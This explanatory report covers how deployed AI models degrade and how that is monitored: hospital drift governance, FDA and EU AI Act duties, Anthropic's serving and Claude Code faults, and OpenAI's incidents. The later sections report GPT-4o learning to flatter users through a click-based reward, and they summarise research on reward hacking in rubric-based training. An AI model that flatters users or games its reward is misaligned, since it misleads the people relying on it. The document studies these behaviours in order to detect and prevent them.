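Owens and colleagues interviewed 21 clinicians, informatics specialists, computer scientists and legal experts. Most knew that models degrade, but none described a well-funded, structured system for monitoring them. One senior official at a large academic hospital recalled that five years earlier nobody had monitored anything, and that the first improvement was to check each model once a year. Owens and colleagues call this a "responsibility vacuum", because many professions help introduce AI but none is clearly responsible for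 maintaining it.

One interviewee described a hospital laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months before a researcher happened to notice that the data made no sense. The fault was in ordinary software, but any prediction model that used those results would have received wrong inputs the whole time. Even a simple drift test might have caught the fault much sooner if somebody had been responsible for reading the alarms.

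Owens and colleagues suspect that some of this ignorance is strategic, because hospitals may avoid liability for harm they did not know about. The interviews support this only indirectly. A shortage of money and staff would produce the same neglect, and the researchers recruited mostly people with academic ties, through personal contacts and recommendations.

Another interviewee feared that models from large academic hospitals would fail unnoticed in small rural clinics. The fear is reasonable, but in Toronto, models transferred well from academic to community hospitals and failed when moved from community to academic ones. Hospitals need to test a model locally instead of guessing how well it will work from where it was developed.

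In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Marcus Schabacker, the head of the US patient-safety non-profit ECRI, urges hospitals to settle who has authority over a tool before they start using it. The article distinguishes between overriding the tool for one patient, suspending it across a unit, and putting it back into use. The last decision is easy to forget, and if nobody is responsible for it, a hospital may either lose a useful tool for good or restart a faulty one because nobody objected.

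Hospitals and manufacturers can each argue that the other should monitor the models. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reports that hospitals want manufacturers to do it because many hospitals lack the resources. The *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) is from the American Hospital Association, which has nearly 5,000 member organisations. Manufacturers can retrain a model, but they can't see when doctors at one hospital begin to order fewer tests. A workable division would be for hospitals to report changes and outcomes to the manufacturer, which would analyse them across all its customers.

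### What US and EU regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. Normally a manufacturer needs new approval for a significant change, which discourages retraining. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm*, final FDA guidance has since December 2024 let manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan in their original application. The plan describes the changes they expect and how they will make and test them. Once the FDA has approved the plan, they can make those changes without applying again.

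Such a plan suits routine retraining. A manufacturer could promise to retrain on recent patients after a drift alarm and release the new version only if it passes a fixed test. Al-Horani and Tadesse point out that the plan is less useful for a change that nobody foresaw. Any list of failure modes drawn up in advance has the same weakness.

The FDA has not settled how manufacturers should monitor a model after sale. In September 2025, it asked in *Request For Public Comment* (2025) how organisations measure performance, which data they use, what leads them to investigate further and how they respond to degradation. The document states that it is not guidance and does not propose a policy. It also uses "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as names for the same thing. If a rule did the same, a company could comply by using input tests that cannot detect concept drift.

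Device makers replied that existing rules are enough. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* describes their proposal to rely on their current quality systems, which cover feedback, complaints and defective products. But a model that slowly becomes less accurate may never prompt a complaint, unlike a device that visibly breaks. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, proposed that Congress create specific rules for models that academic hospitals build for themselves. He argued that neither commercial device rules nor an absence of rules would suit these models.

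Progress since then has been slow. The FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life in January 2025, and it was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year. The FDA (2026) also issued a discussion paper in August on devices that use generative AI, with questions about monitoring after sale. ECRI (2026) announced in December that it had won an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. A month earlier, Schabacker had said ECRI was still looking for hospitals to help develop the method.

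The European Union's AI Act is more definite about who must do the work. Three of its articles set the main duties for the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it:

- Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, take measures against them, and update the analysis with data from actual use.
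- Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The instructions must state the level of accuracy, and a system that keeps learning needs protection against feedback from its own biased outputs.
- Article 72 requires a written plan for monitoring the system after sale. The provider must actively collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use.

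Hospitals must also monitor the system as the instructions describe, under Article 26. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. Each hospital still has to choose who makes the decision to suspend. None of these articles sets a numerical limit for drift or loss of accuracy, so the provider has to choose one and justify it.

These duties do not yet apply. In June 2026, the European Parliament approved an amendment that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as the triage of emergency patients, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), the amendment is meant to make compliance easier while keeping the main provisions. The European Parliament's *AI Act*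 (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the expected year for the Act to take full effect. Meanwhile, the EU's medical device rules require manufacturers to monitor their products after sale, but they contain no specific test for drift.

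## Software faults that degraded Claude in 2025 and 2026

Software faults made Claude's answers worse in two incidents, although the model's weights had not changed and users were asking for the same kinds of help. The faults in August and September 2025 were in Anthropic's serving software. In March and April 2026 they were in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, which controls what the model sees and how long it reasons.

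### Three overlapping faults in 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers reach it directly or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that overlapped in time.

| Fault | Period | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September | Sonnet 4 |
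| Corrupted choice of tokens | 25 August to 2 September | Sonnet 4, and until 28 August also Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 |
| Compiler fault in approximate top-k selection | 26 August to 4 September (Haiku 3.5) or 12 September (Opus 3) | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 |

The first fault began on 5 August, when 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests started going by mistake to servers that Anthropic was preparing for conversations of up to a million tokens. The answers from these servers were worse, but the postmortem does not explain why they handled short requests badly. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over the available servers, accidentally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

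About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The share of users affected was much larger than the share of requests because people send many messages. If each message independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 of them would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouted message. The chances were not independent, however, because a conversation tended to stay on the server where it started. One programmer could therefore get poor answers all afternoon while a colleague noticed nothing. On Google's cloud service, the fault affected less than 0.0004% of requests.

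The second fault was easier to recognise. A misconfigured speed optimisation on the TPU servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear. Some users who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Engineers rolled the change back after eight days.

### A repair that exposed a hidden fault

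The third fault was in how the software picks each token. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. To avoid nonsense, Anthropic's software considers only as many of the most probable tokens as it needs for their probabilities to add up to a threshold such as 0.99. It has to find these tokens quickly, even though the probabilities are spread over many chips because the model is too large for one.

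The top-k operation finds the k highest values. Anthropic used an approximate version, which is faster but may make mistakes among the least probable tokens, and these are normally harmless. Suppose a customer asks how many days they have to return a purchase, and the model gives "30" a probability of 0.90, "thirty" 0.06, "14" 0.03 and everything else 0.01. Dropping the last group changes almost nothing. If the software drops "30" instead, the remaining probabilities total only 0.10, and rescaling them to total 1 raises the chance of the wrong answer "14" from 3% to 30%.

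Anthropic reached that state through a series of sensible steps:

1. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Temperature is the setting for randomness, and at zero the software should always take the most probable token. They added a workaround.
2. In August 2025, they traced the problem to rounding. The model calculated its probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, ran some operations with more precise 32-bit numbers because the chip handles those faster. Two operations could then disagree about which token was the most probable.
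3. On 26 August, they released new code that fixed the rounding. They removed the workaround because they believed it was no longer needed.
4. The workaround had also been hiding a different fault. For certain models and certain batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together), approximate top-k sometimes returned completely wrong tokens. These errors now reached users.
5. Engineers rolled the new code back for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. When users' complaints about Opus 3 turned out to fit the same fault, they rolled it back there too, on 12 September. They never managed to reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change for that model as a precaution.
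6. They replaced approximate top-k with the exact version, which turned out to cost much less speed than it once had, and worked with the compiler's developers on a repair.

In a simplified example, the most likely token has a probability of 0.4010, which the 16-bit format rounds to 0.4004. If one operation sets the cut-off at 0.4010 and another compares the rounded value with it, the token falls below its own cut-off and is dropped.

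The top-k fault was hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, which is easy to mistake for a chatbot's normal randomness.

The engineers had found a real cause of the symptom, so removing the workaround was understandable, but they had not considered that the symptom might have a second cause. An earlier list of failure modes could have helped if it had included "fast top-k omits the most probable token", because engineers can test for that by comparing the fast result with the exact one. It is doubtful that anyone would have thought of this entry, because the approximation was supposed to affect only improbable tokens. Misrouted requests are a much more obvious entry for a company with several kinds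 of server.

### Why the evaluations missed the faults

Before a full release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers try the model, and deployed it to a small "canary" group. These checks did not reveal the faults, partly because a fault that affects a small share of requests barely changes an average.

The following calculation is illustrative, because Anthropic has not published success rates for the affected requests. Suppose that normal requests succeed 80% of the time and affected ones 40% of the time. If a fault touches a share f of traffic, the average success rate is 0.8 − 0.4f. To tell a faulty system from a healthy one, an engineer needs about

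n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

requests from each, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Share of requests affected | Average success rate | Requests needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 79.68% | About 246,000 |
| 16% | 73.6% | About 680 |
| 100% | 40% | About 20 |

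When the share rises twentyfold, the number of requests needed falls by a factor of about 360, because the calculation squares the difference in success rates. An ordinary evaluation therefore had almost no chance of detecting the routing fault in its first three weeks, but could have detected it fairly easily at its peak. The last row is for an engineer who tests only the faulty servers. Testing each group of servers separately takes far fewer requests than testing a mixture of all of them, if somebody has thought to group the servers in the relevant way.

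Anthropic adds that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which makes faults even harder to notice. If affected requests still succeeded 70% of the time, the engineer would need about 3.9 million requests per group to detect the 0.8% fault.

Users send far more requests than any evaluation does, and they began complaining in early August. At first Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual ones, and it opened an investigation only in late August. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load balancing change. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially if users had not submitted them as feedback. Those rules are worth keeping, but they mean that a company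 depends on users to submit examples of faulty responses.

The dated notices in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) show what users learned at the time. On 9 September, 35 days after the routing fault began, Anthropic announced that it had found and resolved two faults. Three days later it added that the second fault had also affected Opus 3. It closed the incident on 17 September.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

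Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the second incident to changes in Claude Code and two related products. Developers who sent requests directly to the model were not affected.

On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. Effort controls how long the model thinks, and longer thinking generally produces better answers. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default, and on 7 April Anthropic reversed the decision.

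Anthropic chose this loss of quality and explained it in a message inside the product, so it was not uncontrolled degradation. The evaluations had also detected the loss. Anthropic's mistake was to underestimate how much users would mind.

The second change was a real fault. Claude Code normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for each edit remain available to Claude. The servers also cache the processed conversation, which reduces the processing needed for the next request, but they clear the cache after a period of inactivity. Resuming a long conversation can then require a lot of processing. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an extreme case described by Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user returns after an hour to a conversation of 900,000 tokens and uses a large part of their usage allowance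 on one message.

On 26 March, Anthropic released a change to reduce this cost. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once and then keep new reasoning as usual. Instead, it deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session.

If a programmer came back from lunch and asked Claude to repair a program, Claude might work out that it must leave one file alone because another program depends on it. Two turns later, the fault would have deleted that reasoning but kept the list of edits, and Claude might well change the file. Users complained that Claude was forgetful and repetitive and made odd choices of tools. Anthropic believes the fault also used up people's allowances faster, because each deletion changed the conversation and made the cached copy useless. A change intended to save computing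 costs therefore probably raised them for these sessions. Anthropic fixed the fault on 10 April.

The third change came on 16 April, with the release of Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed that the limit had lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by about 3%, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

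A loss of that size is easy to miss. If it meant a fall from 80% to 77%, detecting it would take about 2,900 tasks per group by the formula above. Running the same tasks with and without the line would take fewer, because differences in task difficulty cancel out. Someone who runs many evaluations will sometimes see a drop by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation when both models' scores drop.

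Anthropic's staff used Claude Code but did not notice the caching fault. Many of them had a version for testing new features, and a staff-only experiment with how the servers queued messages made the fault harder to reproduce. A separate change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. The fault also got through several human and automated code reviews. Tests rarely leave an hour between two messages. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

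Microsoft's lists of failures in agents include neither "the agent loses its earlier reasoning" nor "an instruction to be brief lowers the quality of code", though both are specific enough to test. To check for the first, a tester could simply resume an old session, continue for several turns, and count the blocks of reasoning.

### The remedies

The table sets Anthropic's main remedies from both postmortems beside the faults they address.

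| Fault | Remedy | Would it have caught the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Continuous evaluations on the servers that customers use | Probably not at 0.8%, unless they compared groups of servers; at 16%, yes |
| Corrupted tokens | A test for unexpected characters before release | Probably, for stray Thai or Chinese text; not for syntax errors |
| Approximate top-k | Exact top-k, and evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones | Exact top-k removes the fault; an evaluation would have needed the right batch size |
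| Lower default effort | A soak period, broader evaluations and gradual rollout | Tests had already found the loss, but a gradual rollout could have shown users' reaction earlier |
| Deleted reasoning | More staff on the public version, and automated code review that sees more of the code | Uncertain |
| Length limit | A broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt, and a test of each line | Very likely, since this is how engineers found it |

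Testing in production, on the servers that customers use, matters because a test run elsewhere may bypass the faulty part. An evaluation sent directly to a healthy server would not have detected the routing fault, however many questions it contained.

The evidence for the new code review is limited. Anthropic later tested two models on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the error when it could see all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 three weeks after the fault, so the model generally available at the time would have missed it. The postmortem also gives no false alarm rate. A reviewer that flags most changes would flag this one too, and engineers would soon stop reading its warnings.

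In a gradual rollout, a company gives a change to a small share of users, compares them with everyone else, and extends the change only if nothing gets worse. A soak period keeps the change at that stage for a fixed time so that slow faults can appear. Even if the comparison misses a fault, it affects fewer people. The method works best when a change affects every request, as the length limit did.

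The caching fault would also have produced a weak signal. If 5% of sessions in the trial group resumed after an hour, and their success rate fell from 80% to 40%, the group's average would fall by two percentage points. Detecting that drop would take about 6,500 sessions per group, but comparing only the resumed sessions would take about 20 per group.

Anthropic promises soak periods and gradual rollout for any change that could trade off against intelligence. Engineers saw the caching change as a way to save money and time, so they might have exempted it from this rule. A safer rule would cover every change to what the model sees. Gradual release can also miss faults, as Anthropic was already using canary groups when the August 2025 faults got through.

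### Complaints about the delay

Anthropic published its explanation on 23 April 2026, 50 days after the first change. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that users felt "gaslit" because the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that the users were largely at fault. Some cancelled their subscriptions. Dave Kennedy, head of the security company TrustedSec, welcomed the explanation but said that "a month to get this out is crummy".

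Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been open, and told Nolan that the problems had specific technical causes, which it had fully documented. It also reset usage limits for all subscribers. Some users suspected that Anthropic had really made the changes to ration scarce computing power. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but says it never deliberately degrades its models. Lower effort and shorter conversations save both time and computing power, so the changes alone don't show which motive mattered more.

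Outside measurements of the decline vary in quality. Kennedy's team measured a 47% drop in code quality. That figure combines defects, security problems and unfinished tasks, and is not comparable with Anthropic's 3%, which concerns one line of the system prompt. Nolan also cites the security company Veracode, which found vulnerabilities in 52% of tasks by Opus 4.7 and 51% by the older Opus 4.1. Veracode's results provide little evidence about the incident because they compare two models instead of the same product before and after the changes.

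The most detailed complaint was an analysis of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, which InfoQ credits to Stella Laurenzo. It found that Claude had begun to do less research before editing code. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), a version of the text posted with a note that Claude had written it from the logs, links the decline to a February update that hid Claude's reasoning from view. Cherny, writing as bcherny, replied that the update changed only the display and not the reasoning. The users seem to have been right that quality had fallen but wrong about at least one cause.

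Anthropic's explanation may still be incomplete. The note above the analysis dates the start of the decline to February, before any of the three changes, although the detailed January logs no longer existed for comparison. After reading five sessions in which Claude had invented facts, bcherny wrote that all five had used high effort, but that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts. He suspected the feature that lets the model choose how long to think on each turn, which the postmortem does not list as a cause. InfoQ reports one user's claim that the length limit stayed in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed it. That user's workaround countered five supposed problems at once, so its success cannot show which of them mattered, though InfoQ treats it as confirmation that the limit did harm.

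A faster public warning would have helped even without a diagnosis. Jethwa, a commentator quoted by LeadDev, says developers most value notices during an incident. Programmers who know a tool may be faulty can check its work more carefully or switch to another. Outside monitoring of endpoints could also provide some warning, but monitoring that tested only the underlying model would have missed the Claude Code faults.

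### Incidents at other companies and later notices

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its coding agent, in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports no single large fault. Engineers found that some older hardware performed slightly worse and removed it. They also found that quality fell when Codex repeatedly summarised a long conversation to make room in its context window, and that an error in token selection had made answers switch language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

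OpenAI's methods addressed several obstacles that Anthropic had met. All OpenAI employees switched to the setup customers used, and engineers tested each type of hardware separately. A new feedback command let them trace a complaint to the machine that had produced the answer. They also removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on or off for some users), which left fewer combinations to check.

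The investigation nevertheless missed a fault that had shipped on 1 October. Fitch, a Codex user, found that a security change had removed settings that tell programs where to find their software libraries. Programs started by Codex then sometimes used other libraries and ran much more slowly. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, 99 days after the release, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. OpenAI's evaluations had covered versions of Codex from before and after the change, but they probably missed the problem because a slow program can still give the right result.

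SOURCE // NEWS's *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* describes a fault at the Chinese developer Zhipu, whose GLM-5 model produced garbled or repetitive text in some coding tasks. Engineers could reproduce the fault only by simulating heavy traffic, and then in only three to five of every 10,000 requests. The servers reused memory before an earlier request had finished writing to it, so one request could corrupt another.

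Zhipu fixed the timing and added a monitor that checks each answer as the servers produce it. The servers use a fast method to guess several tokens ahead, and the main model accepts or rejects the guesses. Unusually few accepted guesses suggest garbled text, and unusually many suggest repetition. If the number is too low or too high, the servers stop the answer. Because the monitor checks every answer separately, it can catch a few bad answers that an average can hide. However, it catches only faults that change how many guesses the model accepts, so a fluent answer based on deleted reasoning would probably pass.

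Users blame the model for many such problems. Vaughan (2026), in *Don't Blame the LLM*, summarises a July 2026 study by Ben Sghaier, Li, Adams and Hassan, which found that the software around the model causes changes in coding agents far more often than people assume. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, likewise concluded that the complaints in the Claude Code incident were justified but that the models were not to blame.

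Later public notices are less informative. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (27 October 2026) announced an investigation without stating whether answers had got worse or requests had failed. In Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (27 November 2026), "degraded performance" meant failed requests. Anthropic announced a fix six minutes after its first notice. Engineers can count failed requests automatically because each one returns an error, whereas a server records a poor answer as a success.

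## Training changes that made ChatGPT flatter users and mention goblins

Unlike the faults in Claude Code and Anthropic's servers, a change in training alters the model's weights, and it can change the model's behaviour in ways nobody intended. OpenAI has explained in unusual detail two cases of such behavioural drift, both of which began with a reward signal. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. From late 2025 ChatGPT mentioned goblins more and more often, and OpenAI took months to find out why.

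### A reward for answers that users liked

In early 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident. According to a longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI updated the model by testing many small training changes separately, then combining them in one new version.

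The reinforcement learning combined several reward signals, including ones for correct answers, safety, and following the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the April changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty.

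A simplified formula shows how a new signal can do this without anyone touching the old one. Let Q be the score from the existing signals, U the score from users' clicks, and w the weight given to the clicks:

R = (1 − w) × Q + w × U

Suppose a user asks whether a café that serves soggy cereal is a good business idea. In this invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on Q and 0.4 on U, and a flattering one scores 0.5 on Q and 0.9 on U.

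| Weight of clicks (w) | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds 0.375, and training then makes flattery more likely. The table also shows why testing each change separately can mislead. If two changes each raise w from 0.2 to 0.3, each looks harmless alone, but together they raise it to 0.4, which is above the threshold. OpenAI likewise reports that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually.

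OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also included fresher training data and changes to memory, and the company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI could have tested the explanation directly by retraining the same update without the click signal, but its account describes no such experiment.

### What each review stage showed

OpenAI had four kinds of check before the release.

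| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talking with the model | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
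| A/B test | A small share of users received the new version, and OpenAI compared their reactions with other users' | Users liked it |

None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI did evaluate models for deception and invented facts, but mainly to track progress, so a poor result would not necessarily have stopped a release.

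A less obvious weakness of the A/B test was that its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the update had trained the model to earn more favourable ones. A good result was therefore to be expected, and was weak evidence that the training had gone well. In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) add that users of the winning version, called HH internally, were more likely to come back each day, but flattery could easily have that effect too.

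The expert testers provided the only warning, and accounts differ on how clear it was. OpenAI wrote that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some were more concerned about tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users, and staff created a channel to discuss its sycophancy. If that is right, people at OpenAI had identified the problem before the release.

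OpenAI released the update because the users in the A/B test had responded well and the testers' objection was subjective. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's explanation, Willison (2025) considers this the biggest mistake. The testers' unease was specific enough to investigate, even though unease can't block every release, since somebody will dislike almost any new version. OpenAI could have given the old and new versions a few hundred bad business plans and false beliefs, which would probably have shown within a day or two whether the testers were right.

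### From release to rollback

OpenAI's response was fast once the update was out:

- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began the rollout, and it finished on Friday.
- By Sunday, early usage and complaints had convinced the company that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery.
- On Monday 28 April, it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours.

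Users noticed the flattery right away. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when one user mockingly proposed a soggy cereal café, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI recognised the problem after three days, and the update was in general use for about four days.

This quick repair was only partial, because the version OpenAI restored, called GG and dating from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. Going back further would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The failure lasted for months if counted from March, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had.

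The flattery was also more serious than an annoying tone. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. The cases extend well beyond the April release, so that update cannot explain them all, and the investigation does not establish how many would have happened without a flattering chatbot. But they do show why rolling back to GG was not enough.

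A list of failure modes drawn up beforehand would certainly have included sycophancy, but OpenAI had no test for it. A researcher had identified the risk in 2021, Anthropic had an evaluation for it in 2022, and OpenAI's own Model Spec discouraged it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which models trained to predict human preferences often favoured convincingly written flattery over accurate answers. Much the same can happen when users' approval becomes a reward.

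### The search for the goblins

The goblins were much harder to anticipate. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign to November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

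OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. A goblin in a metaphor is harmless, and an investigation takes staff time. Goblin mentions then increased by a larger amount with GPT-5.4. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 complained that the word came up in almost every conversation and gave the example "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast".

OpenAI's next analysis compared groups of users. ChatGPT offered several personalities, and one called "Nerdy" had a system prompt that asked for playful language. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The two shares give the difference in frequency per response:

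- Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7 times the overall average
- all other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.34 times the overall average
- ratio: 26.7 / 0.34 ≈ 78

Mentions were thus about 78 times as frequent per response under Nerdy. This ratio is a reason to investigate Nerdy, but it does not prove that training was responsible. The prompt itself encourages odd metaphors, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games.

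Stronger evidence came from the training records. During reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses to the same task. With help from Codex, OpenAI compared the rewards for responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards for responses to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the responses with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Because the comparison was between responses to the same task, the difference can't be explained by some tasks calling for creature words.

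The responses with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. In that case the playfulness would have raised the reward, and mentions of creatures would have increased only because they appeared in the same responses. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the response again would show whether the word itself affected the score. The answer makes little difference to the repair, because training strengthens whatever tends to appear in high-scoring responses, whether or not it caused the high score.

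### How the habit spread beyond one personality

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But researchers who tracked mentions during training found that they rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. If the rate with the prompt rose from 1% to 3%, for instance, a rate of 0.01% without it would rise to about 0.03%. The ratio between the two rates would stay about the same, so a team that tracked only the ratio would miss that the behaviour had spread beyond the Nerdy prompt.

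This kind of transfer is unsurprising because the same weights produce every personality. The prompt changes what the model is likely to write, but Nerdy has no separate weights for training to adjust.

A second route ran through the training data. Developers often save a model's responses and reuse them as examples for fine-tuning. OpenAI describes the resulting loop roughly as follows:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
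2. Some of the high-scoring responses contain a creature word.
3. The model produces that word more often during further training.
4. Developers include some of those responses in the fine-tuning data.
5. The model learns from them to use the word even more.

OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found the words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", although most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

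OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking's mentions of goblins fell. GPT-5.5 launched without that personality but still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without it. Its training had begun before anyone found the cause.

### Sudden and slow changes

The April update changed behaviour for everyone within two days, so users could compare ChatGPT with what they remembered from the same week. A surge of complaints right after a release suggests that the release caused them. Slow drift produces no such surge, because people get used to it and each version may differ only slightly from the one before. For example, an alarm that goes off when a word's frequency doubles between consecutive versions would miss a word that becomes 60% more common with every version. After four versions, that word would be 6.6 times as common. Comparing each new version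 with a fixed older one, as well as with its predecessor, catches this kind of drift.

Such a comparison has to use similar requests, because data drift can also make a word more common. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression that the immediate context gives little reason to use. The review therefore requires repeated observations and checks whether a favourite word appears more often than in similar writing. A single mention of goblins would not meet this standard, and neither would a hundred mentions in conversations about fantasy novels.

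Short tests can also miss a verbal habit that is common in ordinary use. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* tried to reproduce the goblins with short prompts, including one that asked for a creature whose name starts with "G". Without a system prompt, GPT-5.5 gave no goblins in 30 responses to three prompts, while the older GPT-5.2 gave 13. The article took this as evidence against the theory that the habit came from reward training, but OpenAI's investigation soon supported that theory. Arena, a site where people compare models, had meanwhile found a rise in goblin mentions in its own traffic. One commenter who had asked ChatGPT for a wry sense of humour got goblins in every other reply. The habit seems to have depended on a kind of conversation that the short prompts did not imitate.

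Developers could catch such habits earlier, during training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model learns shortcuts that raise its score without improving its answers. The researchers estimated the training step at which each shortcut took hold. In runs based on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, a habit of tone appeared at step 68, one of word choice at step 91, and self-praise at step 460. Changing the detection threshold moved these estimates by at most 11 steps. In another run, a formatting habit could have begun anywhere between steps 301 and 443, depending on the threshold. A developer who saves copies of the model during training could return to one from before a sharp change, but when the change is gradual, it is unclear which copies are free of the habit.

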